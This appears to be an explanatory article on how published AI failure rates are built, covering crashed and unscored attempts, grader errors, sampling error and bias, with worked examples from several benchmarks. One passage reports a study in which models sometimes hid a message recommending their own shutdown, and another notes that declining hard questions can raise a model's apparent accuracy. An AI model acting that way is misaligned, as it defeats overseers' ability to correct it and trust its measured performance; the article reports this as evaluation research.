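# Excluded attempts and grader errors in AI failure rates

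## What a reported failure rate is made of

An AI failure rate is the share of attempts in a test at which an AI system did not do what the test required. Developers publish failure rates, or the corresponding success rate or accuracy, for tasks such as repairing software and answering factual questions, and companies consult them when choosing which model to deploy. The rate is the number of attempts that a checking procedure marked as failures, divided by the number of attempts counted. Either number can be wrong, and a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone.

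### From task list to percentage

A test of this sort is called an evaluation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the basic procedure as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. Evaluators start with a list of tasks, each with defined inputs and a criterion for success. An attempt (Anthropic's word is "trial") is one run of the system on one task, and evaluators often schedule several attempts per task because a language model's output varies between runs. The grader is whatever issues the verdict on an attempt. A program called the evaluation harness launches the attempts, records each step and adds up the verdicts.

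Terminal-Bench, for example, is a set of 89 technical tasks for AI agents, which are language models together with the software that gives them tools. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), each task has a written instruction, an environment (a packaged computer system with the necessary files), a reference solution known to work, test code that runs after the agent stops, and limits on processor, memory and time.

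An attempt can drop out at any point along this route. The environment may fail to start, or the model's provider may cut the connection partway through the attempt. Even a finished attempt may yield no verdict. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that run server infrastructure, allows for the possibility that an agent damages its environment so badly that the grader cannot run. When Buchanan and colleagues sorted Terminal-Bench attempts by outcome, they filtered out those spoiled by infrastructure errors, which were roughly 27% of the total. They kept attempts that ran out of time and graded whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of these attempts passed.

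Suppose evaluators plan 1,000 attempts and fix that number before they see any result. They get a pass or fail verdict on 940, which are the scored attempts. The other 60 are missing attempts, whatever the reason they have no verdict. Coverage, the number of scored attempts divided by the number of planned attempts, is 94%. The grader marks 94 of the 940 scored attempts as failures, and the evaluators publish a failure rate of 94/940, or 10%.

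Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a real case with similar proportions in *From Evidence to Action*, which tested agents on tasks such as issuing refunds and updating records. In one experiment, they planned 1,980 attempts and scored 1,786, a coverage of 90.2%, because infrastructure failures removed the other 194. The overall coverage hides the fact that 184 of the missing attempts came from two of the ten systems, both built on the model Qwen3.8. Those two had coverage of about 54%, while the other eight had more than 99%. The paper reports the coverage of the two Qwen systems but not their accuracy.

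### Kinds of grader

For software tasks, the grader is usually a test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a reported bug in Python software. As Anthropic explains, the agent's fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the tests that succeeded before.

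Evaluators can write an answer key for factual questions. For example, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a question on the boiling point of triphosgene. The key gives 206 °C and accepts values from 203 to 206 °C.

Answers rarely match the wording of the answer key exactly, so evaluators often use a language model, called a judge model, to grade them. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used one in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* to grade answers to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. One of their examples asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 football World Cup. The key lists Wout Weghorst. Under their rules, a response that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect because it contradicts the key. A judge model can also grade without a key, using a written list of criteria.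 In Anthropic's example, the judge model grades a customer-support conversation on criteria that include whether the agent showed empathy.

The grader can also be a person. To check their judge model on questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had annotators mark every sentence in each response that contained a contradiction. Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators commonly reserve it for checking a cheaper grader.

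All of these graders make mistakes. They can pass a failed attempt (a missed failure) or mark a successful one as a failure (a false alarm). Evaluators can measure how often a grader catches real failures (its sensitivity) and how often it passes real successes (its specificity), but the published percentage doesn't include either figure.

### What the 10% is a percentage of

In the invented evaluation, 10% is the failure rate among attempts that received a verdict. Many readers will take it for the failure rate among all attempts, and some evaluators would have divided by 1,000. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a test in which agents build and use structured descriptions of a field of knowledge, keeps every launched attempt in the denominator, including those that broke down because of infrastructure problems, and counts an attempt as a success only if the success is confirmed. If all 60 missing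 attempts were launched, this rule adds them to the 94 failures, and the rate becomes 154/1,000, or 15.4%. *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of how agents retrieve stored skills, leaves infrastructure failures out of its averages, so its rule would give 10% for the same system behaviour.

The choice matters even when every attempt finishes normally, because a system can decline to answer. Wei and colleagues handled this by publishing two numbers for each model: the share of all questions it answered correctly, and the share it answered correctly out of those it attempted. Cheng and colleagues did the same for FACTS Parametric, 2,104 factual questions that a model must answer from memory, and also reported how often each model declined. Turned around into failure rates, their results for three OpenAI models look like this:

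| Model | Declined to answer | No correct answer, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions attempted | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.9% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 44.3% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.6% | 84.0% | 50.4% | 16.4% |

(The last column comes from subtraction, so it includes the odd response on which the judge model could not decide.)

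A different model does best on each of the three failure rates. The first rate matters most to someone who needs an answer every time, and o3 does best on it by a narrow margin. GPT-5 has the lowest error rate among the answers it gives. GPT-5 mini gives its users the fewest false statements because it declines two questions in three. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model does best on plain accuracy by guessing, but that holding back can improve its accuracy on the questions it attempts.

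### The quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate

An estimand is the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies the term to published rankings of AI agents and argues that a score has a definite meaning only if the evaluator states which system it describes, which population of tasks it covers, and which source of verdicts it uses. His running example is a pair of SWE-bench systems with success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks in 500. These rates weight every task equally, so software projects with more tasks count for more. Weighting each project equally changes the estimand and may favour the other system.

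The estimand also includes the definition of failure. In one group of tasks, Lin and colleagues require an agent to investigate a request, find that it should not act, and stop. The agent fails if it acts or if it stops before it has finished investigating. Claude Opus 5, run in the Claude Code software, failed 36.6% of these tasks. For all ten systems, most failures in this group occurred because the agent stopped too early, without taking any consequential action, and Lin and colleagues warn against reading the score as a rate of unsafe actions.

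For the invented evaluation, let the estimand be the true failure rate: the share of all 1,000 planned attempts that failed by the evaluation's own definition of failure. The published 10% is the apparent failure rate, the share of scored attempts that the grader marked as failures. The gap between them has exactly two parts:

apparent rate − true rate = (false alarms − missed failures) ÷ scored attempts + (1 − coverage) × (true failure rate of scored attempts − true failure rate of missing attempts)

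The part before the plus sign is grader error, and the part after it comes from the missing attempts. If the grader is perfect and 24 of the 60 missing attempts failed (40%), the second part is 0.06 × (10% − 40%), or −1.8 percentage points, and the true failure rate is 11.8%. If the grader instead raised 20 false alarms and missed 6 failures, the scored attempts contain 80 real failures and the missing ones still contain 24, so the true rate is 10.4%. The published 10% is close to that only because the two errors offset each other.

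### Sampling error and bias

A third source of error, sampling error, affects even an evaluation with full coverage and a perfect grader. The number of failures varies when the same system repeats the same tasks. Sampling error is the difference between the true failure rate of these 1,000 attempts and the rate the system would show in the long run.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between identical runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three models, two versions of the surrounding software and two settings of temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are). They ran each of the twelve combinations through all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each combination's setup stayed the same across its ten runs, but its highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points,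 depending on the combination. One model averaged 23.9% success, with scores ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes chance, did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in how the hardware processes a request can change a word, which then affects the text that follows. In one pair of attempts at the same task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged slightly in phrasing. One attempt then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

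More attempts reduce this kind of error. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation they observed, an evaluator needs about 9 full passes per system to reliably detect a real difference of 2 points, and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. Few leaderboards run nearly that many. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten SWE-bench Verified systems and found that 39 of the differences were too small or too uncertain to conclude that one system was better.

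The size of the sampling error again depends on the estimand. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards institute's publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, separates a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Bjarnason and colleagues kept the tasks fixed, so their ranges cover only the variation between reruns.

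Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from such a wider population and recommends that evaluators report a standard error with every score. For a rate p over n independent attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 10% and n = 940, the standard error is 0.98 percentage points and the 95% interval is roughly 8.1% to 11.9%. The interval should be wider if the attempts include repeats of the same task, because those are not independent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one.

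Missing attempts and grader mistakes, by contrast, produce bias, an error that stays the same size however many attempts the evaluators add. In the case with a perfect grader and a true rate of 11.8%, an evaluation ten times larger with the same proportions would have 10,000 planned attempts, 9,400 scored and 940 marked as failures. The reported rate would still be 10%, but the interval would narrow to between 9.4% and 10.6%. It would then exclude the true rate, which the smaller evaluation's interval just included.

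Running more attempts doesn't correct grader error either. On one Terminal-Bench task, polyglot-c-py, agents had an average pass rate of 5%. After the maintainers fixed the test code without changing the instruction or resource limits, Buchanan and colleagues measured a pass rate of 80%. More attempts under the old tests would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

### Why the direction of the error matters

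Sampling error is about as likely to raise a failure rate as to lower it, whereas bias shifts it in one direction. The published rate is too low if the missing attempts failed more often than the scored ones, and too high if they failed less often. The practical effect of the bias depends on what the test counts as a failure.

A fault in the test harness might cut off long attempts, so that they are left out of the failure rate. In a safety test, where failure means a harmful action, an agent may need many steps before it can do harm. The lost attempts would then include a disproportionate number of failures, and the published failure rate would be too low. In a capability test, the long attempts may be the ones in which the agent persisted until it solved a hard task, while the short ones include those in which it gave up. The same fault would then remove successes and make the system look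 less capable than it is. If the capability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, this error also makes the system look safer than it is.

In safety tests, evaluators may also be tempted to record a crashed run as a pass, because an agent that crashed before it did anything appears to have done no harm. In their experiments on withheld evidence, Lin and colleagues treat crashed runs as missing and do not accept the absence of an action as proof that the agent correctly refused. In the invented evaluation, recording the 60 missing attempts as passes would lower the published failure rate from 10% to 9.4%, even though nobody knows whether the agent would have passed them.

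## How evaluations sort attempts that produce no usable verdict

A crash is one of several ways an attempt can end without an answer that the grader can mark right or wrong. Evaluators must then decide whether to count the attempt as a failure or exclude it from the rate. A common approach is to identify whether the fault lay in the model's output, the infrastructure (the machines, network and model service that keep the attempt running) or the grader. If the fault lay in the model's output, the attempt counts as a failure. Otherwise, it counts as a missing attempt.

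### The possible outcomes

Apart from a correct answer, an attempt can end in eight main ways:

| Outcome | What happened | Whose output failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The grader read the answer and found it incorrect | The model's |
| Unreadable format | The model answered, but the grader could not find the answer in the text | Usually the model's |
| Empty output | The response contained no text | Unclear without further records |
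| Refusal | The model, or a safety filter around it, declined the task | The model's or the filter's |
| Limit reached | The attempt used up its allowance of tokens, steps or time | Usually the model's |
| Environment crash | The computer system in which the agent was working stopped | The infrastructure's, unless the agent caused the crash |
| Model-service error | The provider's service returned an error instead of a response | The infrastructure's |
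| No verdict from the grader | The attempt finished, but the grader crashed or gave an unreadable verdict | The grader's |

Logs often record only a symptom, so these outcomes are easy to confuse. For example, a response that hits its token limit may stop before the answer and then look like a formatting mistake.

Evaluators' own software can also make a good answer unreadable. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing exams for health professions. Some models write their choice as \boxed{3}, a typesetting command. Software that passes the response along can turn the first two characters into a backspace, which the cleaning step deletes, leaving "oxed{3}". The grading program accepts this damaged form, so the model still gets credit. But the program does not split comma-separated lists, so a model gets no credit if it writes two correct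 options as one piece of text instead of as separate items in the requested format.

Empty outputs are harder to explain. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) put 236 questions about language and literature to 17 models and received 41 blanks among 4,012 responses. Six came from Claude Fable 5, which returned no text in three tries at each of those questions, and no reason was recorded. Another six came from Gemma 4 26B, of which two were empty responses and four lacked the answer field. In a second run with reworded questions, Fable failed to answer 47 times, and the logs show that a content filter blocked all 47 answers.

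A refusal can also look like an ordinary wrong answer. One question called for an analysis of Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. A grader that checks only for the expected analysis would mark this as wrong without recording that the model had avoided the question for safety reasons.

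A slow model service can push an attempt past a time limit but not past a step limit, which counts only the agent's actions. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 146 problems in biological data analysis and stopped each attempt after 100 steps. All 119 attempts that reached the limit came from two Grok models, which averaged about seven formatting errors per attempt and often got stuck retrying. After checking by hand, the researchers attributed these errors to the models and ruled out unclear instructions and infrastructure bugs.

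### Inspect's scoring policy

The documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, includes a *Scoring Policy* with detailed rules for sorting attempts. The grading code, called a scorer, can return a verdict, raise an error or mark the attempt as unscored.

The rate includes only attempts with a verdict. These include answers in the wrong format and attempts in which the model produced nothing to grade, such as an empty response or a refusal that the scorer detects. The software labels a wrong or unusable answer INCORRECT and a missing answer NOANSWER, but it scores both as zero.

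An error means that something broke, either because of a temporary problem, such as a network interruption, or because of a defect, such as a bug in the grading code or a question without a usable reference answer. An attempt is unscored when grading finishes without a verdict, typically because the scorer could not find a grade in the judge model's reply. Unreadable text from the judge model therefore leads to a missing attempt, while unreadable text from the tested model counts as a failure.

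A scorer can attach a reason code to its result. Three standard codes refer to the tested model: `invalid_response_format`, `refusal` and `no_response`. `grader_failed` means the grader gave no usable verdict, and `scoring_failed` covers other faults in the scorer. Codes are optional, so a missing code does not show that grading worked.

The documentation illustrates the rules with four attempts. One answer is correct, one is incorrect, the scorer crashes on the third, and the judge model's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 if the evaluators have set it to continue after errors. By default, it stops the whole run at the first error.

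If the third attempt breaks while the model is still working and the evaluators have turned on an option called `score_on_error`, the scorer grades whatever the model had produced by that point. If it marks this partial work as incorrect, accuracy falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Counting all four planned attempts would give 1/4. The failure rate is therefore 50%, 67% or 75%, depending on the rule.

In the original version of the example, the summary lists two scored attempts and one unscored attempt. The crashed attempt is in neither count and appears only in its own record. A reader who added the two counts would conclude that the evaluation had three attempts. The unscored count also leaves out any attempt for which the scorer returns nothing.

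Running each task more than once can hide more unscored attempts. By default, Inspect averages the attempts at each task before it calculates the overall rate and the counts. If one attempt at a task is correct and the other is unscored, the average is 1.0, and the summary shows one scored task and no unscored ones. An evaluation with 500 tasks and two attempts at each could fail to score one attempt on every task and still report 500 scored and none unscored, although its coverage would be 50%. Averaging also turns the NOANSWER label into a plain zero and can discard reason codes that differ between attempts. The original results remain in the records of individual attempts.

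Other settings change which attempts count. According to Inspect's *Handling Errors*, a refusal by the provider's content filter is not an error by default, and the scorer grades whatever the agent has produced. Evaluators can choose to treat these refusals as errors, which normally excludes them from the rate. They can also have the software repeat attempts that end in errors. If the judge model's service fails, the repeat can include running the tested model again, which gives it a second try.

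The status of a whole run is a poor guide to how many of its attempts received a verdict. If the evaluation program itself stops unexpectedly, the attempts in progress normally run again later. Some may hang every time, so evaluators can choose to close them as errors. Once every expected attempt has a final record, the log can receive the status "success" even though some attempts have no verdict.

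### When the agent may have caused the crash

MASEval's *Exception Handling*, a guide to another software library for testing agents, attributes a tool failure to the agent or the infrastructure depending on whether the agent's input passes the tool's check. If an agent passes text to a tool that requires a number, the check fails and the attempt counts against the agent. If the input passes the check and the tool then breaks, the library classes this as an environment error and excludes the attempt from the rate by default. It also excludes attempts that exceed their deadline and those in which the language model playing the user fails.

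The guide's example has 100 tasks, of which 92 are scored and 60 succeed. The library reports a success rate of 60/92, or 65.2%, whereas dividing by all planned tasks would give 60%. The corresponding failure rates are 34.8% and 40%. The example lists 60 successes, 8 agent errors, 5 environment errors and 2 user-simulator errors. It does not give outcomes for the other 25 tasks, so readers cannot check which of them belong in the 92.

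The input check is easy to apply because it doesn't require investigating causes, but it can exclude failures that the agent caused. One of MASEval's examples of an environment error is a database query that times out after 30 seconds. An overloaded database could cause this, but so could an agent that requested far more data than it needed. The input was valid in both cases, so the check excludes both attempts.

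The same difficulty arises when an agent runs out of memory. Agents often work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a fixed amount of memory. An agent might load a huge file all at once and exceed that limit, causing the operating system to kill the container. Inspect classifies a killed container as a temporary malfunction, like a network interruption, and would record an error without a score. MASEval would classify this as an environment error because the agent's command was valid and failed during execution. Both rules classify the crash by where it appeared, although the agent's choice of method caused it.

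Whether an attempt that runs out of memory should count as a failure depends on what the task required. In Terminal-Bench, for example, if a task's reference solution runs within the memory limit, an agent that exceeds the limit has failed the task under the stated conditions, since it could have used less memory by reading files in smaller pieces. But if the host machine ran short because the evaluators started too many containers at once, the infrastructure failed, even if the agent's command used up the last of the memory. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need records of the container's memory limit, its peak memory use and the state of the host. Without them, the cause is unknown, and the attempt is best left as missing.

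Turning on `score_on_error` is a poor way to count memory failures against the agent. It applies to every attempt that breaks while the model is working, so it also grades attempts interrupted by a network fault. And if the test suite has to run inside the crashed container, the scorer will probably fail too. Inspect then records an error and no score, as it would without the option.

### Counting every non-answer as a failure

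Evaluators can count every attempt without an answer as a failure, which spares them from deciding whether the model was to blame. Xun and colleagues do this for refusals, unreadable answers, model-service errors and responses that they could not recover. They argue that the rule keeps the denominator the same for every model and prevents a model from improving its score by declining difficult questions. They also point out that a licensing exam tests whether answers are correct, and a missing answer is not correct. They exclude only the 93 questions that the Japanese health ministry withdrew or for which it published no single usable answer. These exclusions apply to every model, so the comparison stays even.

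Counting blank answers as wrong can penalise a sensible response. Xun and colleagues removed the images from questions that depended on them, to see how much each model relied on the pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5 models sometimes left the answer blank and explained that the figure was missing. These responses counted as wrong, while a model that guessed would have got some of the questions right by luck. In a separate check, the researchers made the GPT-5 models guess and concluded that the refusals reflected real uncertainty.

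A crash may leave no record, in which case an average over the available records covers fewer tasks without showing the omission. Workman and colleagues ran each system three times on their 146 problems. To catch missing records, they compared every run with a complete reference run and recorded any missing problem as a failure. They also counted attempts that crashed or reached the step limit as failures, and flagged the crashes.

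Counting attempts that reached the step limit noticeably lowers the two Grok models' combined pass rate. Their published accuracies imply 208 passes in 876 attempts, or 23.7%. Excluding the 119 attempts that reached the limit would raise the rate to 27.5%, about level with GPT-5.1's 27.4%. Those attempts ended in loops that the models themselves caused, so there is a good case for counting them.

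Workman and colleagues call their treatment of missing data conservative because it penalises systems that crash. It is conservative when the main danger is overrating a system, but not when the test measures dangerous capabilities.

The rule's drawback is greatest when one system loses many attempts for technical reasons. Foster and colleagues gave every blank response zero, including 860 of the 36,227 responses in their run with reworded questions. Of these 860, 757 came from Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, making up 35.5% of its responses. They contained only token identifiers, the numbers that stand for pieces of text inside a model. The fault could have been in the model or in the software that converts its output into text.

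Ministral 3 14B Reasoning earned 19.3% of the available marks when blanks counted as zero, while its sister model, Ministral 3 14B Instruct, earned 27.9%. Foster and colleagues then removed the blanks and recalculated both scores on the remaining 199 of 222 questions. Reasoning rose to 29.8% and Instruct to 28.3%. The first comparison is useful for choosing between the models as the researchers ran them. The second is a better measure of answer quality, although it omits the 23 questions on which Reasoning never produced a readable response.

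They also tried a third method on the scores from human graders, keeping only the questions for which all 17 models had returned some text. No model's score moved by more than 1.3 percentage points, and the top eight places did not change. This method compares every model on the same questions without counting blanks as wrong answers. However, one model's blank removes the question for all the others, including those that answered it well, so the number of usable questions can shrink quickly as evaluators add unreliable models.

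### Counting only the agent's own failures

Lin and colleagues sort these attempts by what caused the problem. They count an invalid tool call as a failure, and also running out of the allowed time or queries if the agent was responsible. They don't score an attempt when the infrastructure fails. They allow a limited number of retries after brief network and service errors, but never automatically repeat an action with real consequences, such as a refund.

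One paper calculates some results from scored attempts only and others from all planned attempts, counting unscored ones as unsuccessful. It separately reports coverage, the share of planned attempts that were scored. In the main experiment, coverage was 100%, so both methods gave the same overall results. In a set of additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 planned attempts were scored, so the choice of method could change the overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point. In the ten-system experiment, coverage was 90.2%, so the choice could change the overall rate by almost ten points.

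Attribution keeps infrastructure faults out of the failure rate, but it requires good logs and a judgement about each unusual case. Even when the attribution is correct, different kinds of model failure can be counted together. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues asked agents to allow, block or defer a proposed action in 99 scenarios. They ran each scenario twice, once with the evidence supplied and once requiring the agent to retrieve it, and counted invalid outputs as incorrect.

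In the software that the researchers used for all five models, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.2 points lower when it had to retrieve the evidence than when it had the evidence from the start. It also produced 24 invalid outputs when retrieving, against 5 with the evidence supplied. The 19 extra invalid outputs are equivalent to 19 percentage points, so formatting could account for most of the gap. GLM-5.2, in the same software, scored 10.1 points higher when retrieving, and produced only one invalid output, against 23 with the evidence supplied. Lin and colleagues therefore warn against attributing these gaps purely to differences in how well the agents reason about evidence.

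In the invented evaluation, suppose the logs show that the agent used up its time through its own actions in 20 of the 60 missing attempts and the infrastructure failed in the other 40. Under the attribution rule, the 20 become scored failures. The failure rate rises from 10% to 114/960, or 11.9%, and coverage rises to 96%. Counting all 60 as failures would give a failure rate of 15.4%. If the logs did not record the causes, the evaluators could calculate the 10% and the 15.4%, but not the 11.9%.

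## When crashes, time limits and reruns bias the failure rate

The published failure rate covers only the attempts that evaluators don't count as missing. The gap between this rate and the true rate depends on how many attempts are missing and how often they would have failed. Evaluators can count the missing attempts, but they usually have to guess their failure rate.

### The size of the bias

Assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes. Let m be the share of planned attempts that are missing, S the failure rate of the scored attempts, and M the failure rate that the missing attempts would have had without the fault that removed them. The true failure rate is the weighted average of the two groups:

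true rate = (1 − m) × S + m × M

The reported rate is S alone. Subtracting the true rate from it gives the bias, which is the missing-attempts part of the formula given earlier:

reported rate − true rate = m × (S − M)

In the invented evaluation, m is 6% and S is 10%. If 60% of the missing attempts would have failed, they add 36 failures to the 94 already counted, and the true rate is 130/1,000, or 13.0%. The reported rate is therefore 3 percentage points too low, which matches the formula's result of 0.06 × (10% − 60%) = −3 percentage points.

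The bias can never be larger than the share of attempts that are missing, so an evaluation that loses 1% of its attempts is wrong by at most one percentage point. Even a small bias can be large relative to the failure rate when failures are rare. If the reported failure rate is 1%, 6% of attempts were lost, and those attempts would have failed 10% of the time, the true rate is 1.54%, about one and a half times the reported rate.

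Biases cancel out in a comparison of two systems only if they are equal, which is unlikely when the systems lose different shares of their attempts. If one system loses 20% of its attempts and another loses 1%, every 10 points of difference between S and M shifts the first system's failure rate by 2 points and the second's by 0.1.

### Three kinds of missing attempt

Statisticians, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, sort missing data into three kinds according to what affects an observation's chance of going missing.

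Attempts are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one does not depend on the task, the system or the result. This would happen, for example, if a network failure stopped a random selection of attempts before the model produced any text. The missing attempts would then have failed about as often as the scored ones, so leaving them out would only make the estimated failure rate somewhat less precise.

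Attempts are "missing at random", a confusing name, if the chance of losing one depends on something the evaluators recorded, but not on the result among attempts that share the same recorded value. *Mingbird* (2026), a study of software for running agents on small models, may include an example. One agent it tested lost eight runs when the connection to the model dropped, all with models of 4 or 12 billion parameters and none with the 35-billion-parameter model. If the dropped connections for each model were unrelated to how the runs were going, that model's surviving runs are a fair guide to its lost ones. The evaluators can then calculate a failure rate for each model and weight it by the number of runs planned for that model.

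The same correction works for the invented evaluation if the chance of losing an attempt depends on task length. Suppose half of the 1,000 planned attempts were at short tasks and half at long ones, and all 60 missing attempts were at long tasks. The agent failed 28 of the 500 short attempts and 66 (15%) of the 440 scored long ones. If the missing attempts would have failed at the same rate as the scored long ones, they add nine failures, and the corrected rate is 103/1,000, or 10.3%.

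Attempts are missing not at random (also called informative missingness) if the chance of losing one depends on how it would have turned out, even among attempts that look the same in the records. For example, an agent may solve a task in ten minutes on one attempt and spend three hours on the next. The longer attempt is more likely to fail and more likely to be running when a server goes down. Weighting by task does not remove this bias, because both attempts are at the same task.

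Evaluators can't tell from the scored results alone whether a loss was informative, because they would need the missing results to check. They have to rely on other evidence, such as what caused each loss and how far the attempt had got.

### The argument for leaving crashes out

The usual argument for leaving crashed attempts out of the failure rate has two premises:

1. The cause of the crash lies outside the model.
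2. The crashed attempts would have failed as often as the others.

The conclusion that leaving them out does no harm follows from the second premise alone, because the bias is zero whenever S equals M. The first premise, which evaluators tend to offer as a reason to believe the second, is only weak support for it. A power cut has nothing to do with the model, yet it is more likely to interrupt an attempt that takes three hours than one that takes ten minutes.

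Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides evidence on both premises. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks. The strictest setting gave each container the memory and processing power that the benchmark specifies and killed any container that exceeded them. The other settings allowed containers to use more, and the loosest had no cap.

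| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| As specified (1x) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much (3x) | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, the share of attempts lost to errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate did not clearly rise. Anthropic concludes that most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. It also reports seeing agents explore, hit the limit and stop without having been on the way to a correct solution. If this is right, the second premise is false, and leaving out the crashes makes the model look better than it is. Suppose the scored attempts failed 40% of the time and the crashed ones, 5.8% of all attempts, would have failed 90% of the time. Leaving out the crashed attempts would then lower the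 failure rate by 2.9 points.

The comparison of success rates is weak evidence that the rescued attempts did worse than the others. Suppose the model normally solves 60% of tasks and crashes count as failures. If the rescued 3.7% of attempts had succeeded as often as the others, the overall success rate would have risen by only 2.2 points. Anthropic says that success rates across the moderate settings varied by just under 2 points and treats this as noise, so the experiment cannot distinguish a 2-point rise from no rise. Anthropic's observations of the crashed attempts are more direct evidence, but the article does not say how many would have failed.

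Anthropic says that most of the errors in its original setup were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks. For instance, a momentary rise in memory use could kill a container in which the agent would otherwise have succeeded. But some crashes resulted from the model's own approach. One task, bn-fit-modify, requires the agent to fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Excluding the crashes on this task would hide that difference between the models.

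Giving the agent more memory can prevent crashes, but it can also change what the test measures. Between a cap of three times the specified amount and no cap, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from an error had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Anthropic attributes the extra gain to approaches that need a lot of resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests. It recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container is killed, with the gap set so that scores at the two ends differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specified amount met this condition.

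The size of the effect depends on the tasks. Anthropic also varied the memory available on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. The success rate was only 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the memory, as expected, since these tasks need less of it. On Terminal-Bench, other Claude models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other developers.

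### Errors in the model service

Many evaluators use a model over the internet through a company that runs it, and these providers introduce errors of their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, tested several openly available models through different providers. It used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and averaged four runs. It retried each question up to three times after an error and counted any remaining errors as failures.

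Some of the errors had little to do with the answer. Several providers rejected requests because they had received too many, which substantially lowered the scores Epoch AI recorded for them. Other errors were more likely to affect long answers. Some providers cut responses off below the maximum length they advertised, and a few responses ran past the ten-minute time limit. The cut-offs are the provider's fault, so the first premise holds for them. But if a model writes longer answers to the questions it finds hard, the lost answers would have been wrong more often than the rest, and the second premise fails.

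Service errors also affect some models more than others. Epoch AI found that providers were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than older models such as Qwen3. Counting service errors as failures therefore tends to penalise new models, the ones independent evaluators most want to test quickly. Epoch AI counted them as failures because it wanted to measure the providers. For the model scores on its website, it normally makes sure no errors remain before reporting a result.

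Infrastructure problems can also remove whole tasks. According to Epoch AI, such problems led OpenAI to test its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. Leaving out this 4.6% of the tasks shifts the reported failure rate by about half a point for every 10 points by which the models' failure rate on the missing tasks would differ from their rate on the rest.

### Checking whether the losses were selective

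Evaluators can look for signs that the loss of attempts was related to how the model behaved, as Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did in *Propensity Inference*. They tested how often 23 models took actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. About 6% of the attempts failed to complete, and another 1% failed at first but completed when the software retried them.

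The researchers were concerned that these losses could distort the results in two ways. First, a particular action by the model might crash the test environment, or a long output might cause a request to fail. Second, errors might strike at random moments and remove a larger share of long attempts than short ones, which would distort the results if long attempts were more or less likely to contain the behaviour.

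To check, they scanned the error messages. More than 95% of the errors came from outside the test environment, for example when the software tried to fetch the key it needed to use the model. The errors were also clustered in time, with every new attempt failing for a short period before the failures stopped. The researchers concluded that most of the lost attempts had ended before the model produced anything, so its behaviour could not have affected which ones were lost.

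This is good evidence that the overall result is sound. The errors that did not come from outside affected less than 0.3% of attempts. Even if the model would have misbehaved in all of them, the overall rate of 21% would rise by only about a quarter of a point. The conclusion is less secure for particular combinations of model and test environment, because many had rates close to zero and a few selective losses could matter. Because the errors were bunched, an outage could also remove many attempts by whichever models were running at the time. Järviniemi and colleagues gave each model equal weight when they combined results, which reduces the effect of such uneven losses.

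Checking individual errors can also show that the model caused one. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), one of 720 planned attempts had no verdict. According to the record, the model had asked to use a text-search tool that the rules prohibited at that stage. The software rejected the request, and retries did not fix the problem. The study treated the attempt as missing, although the model's request had caused the error. It then repeated the analysis with the attempt as a success and as a failure, which changed the measured difference between the groups by only 0.42 points.

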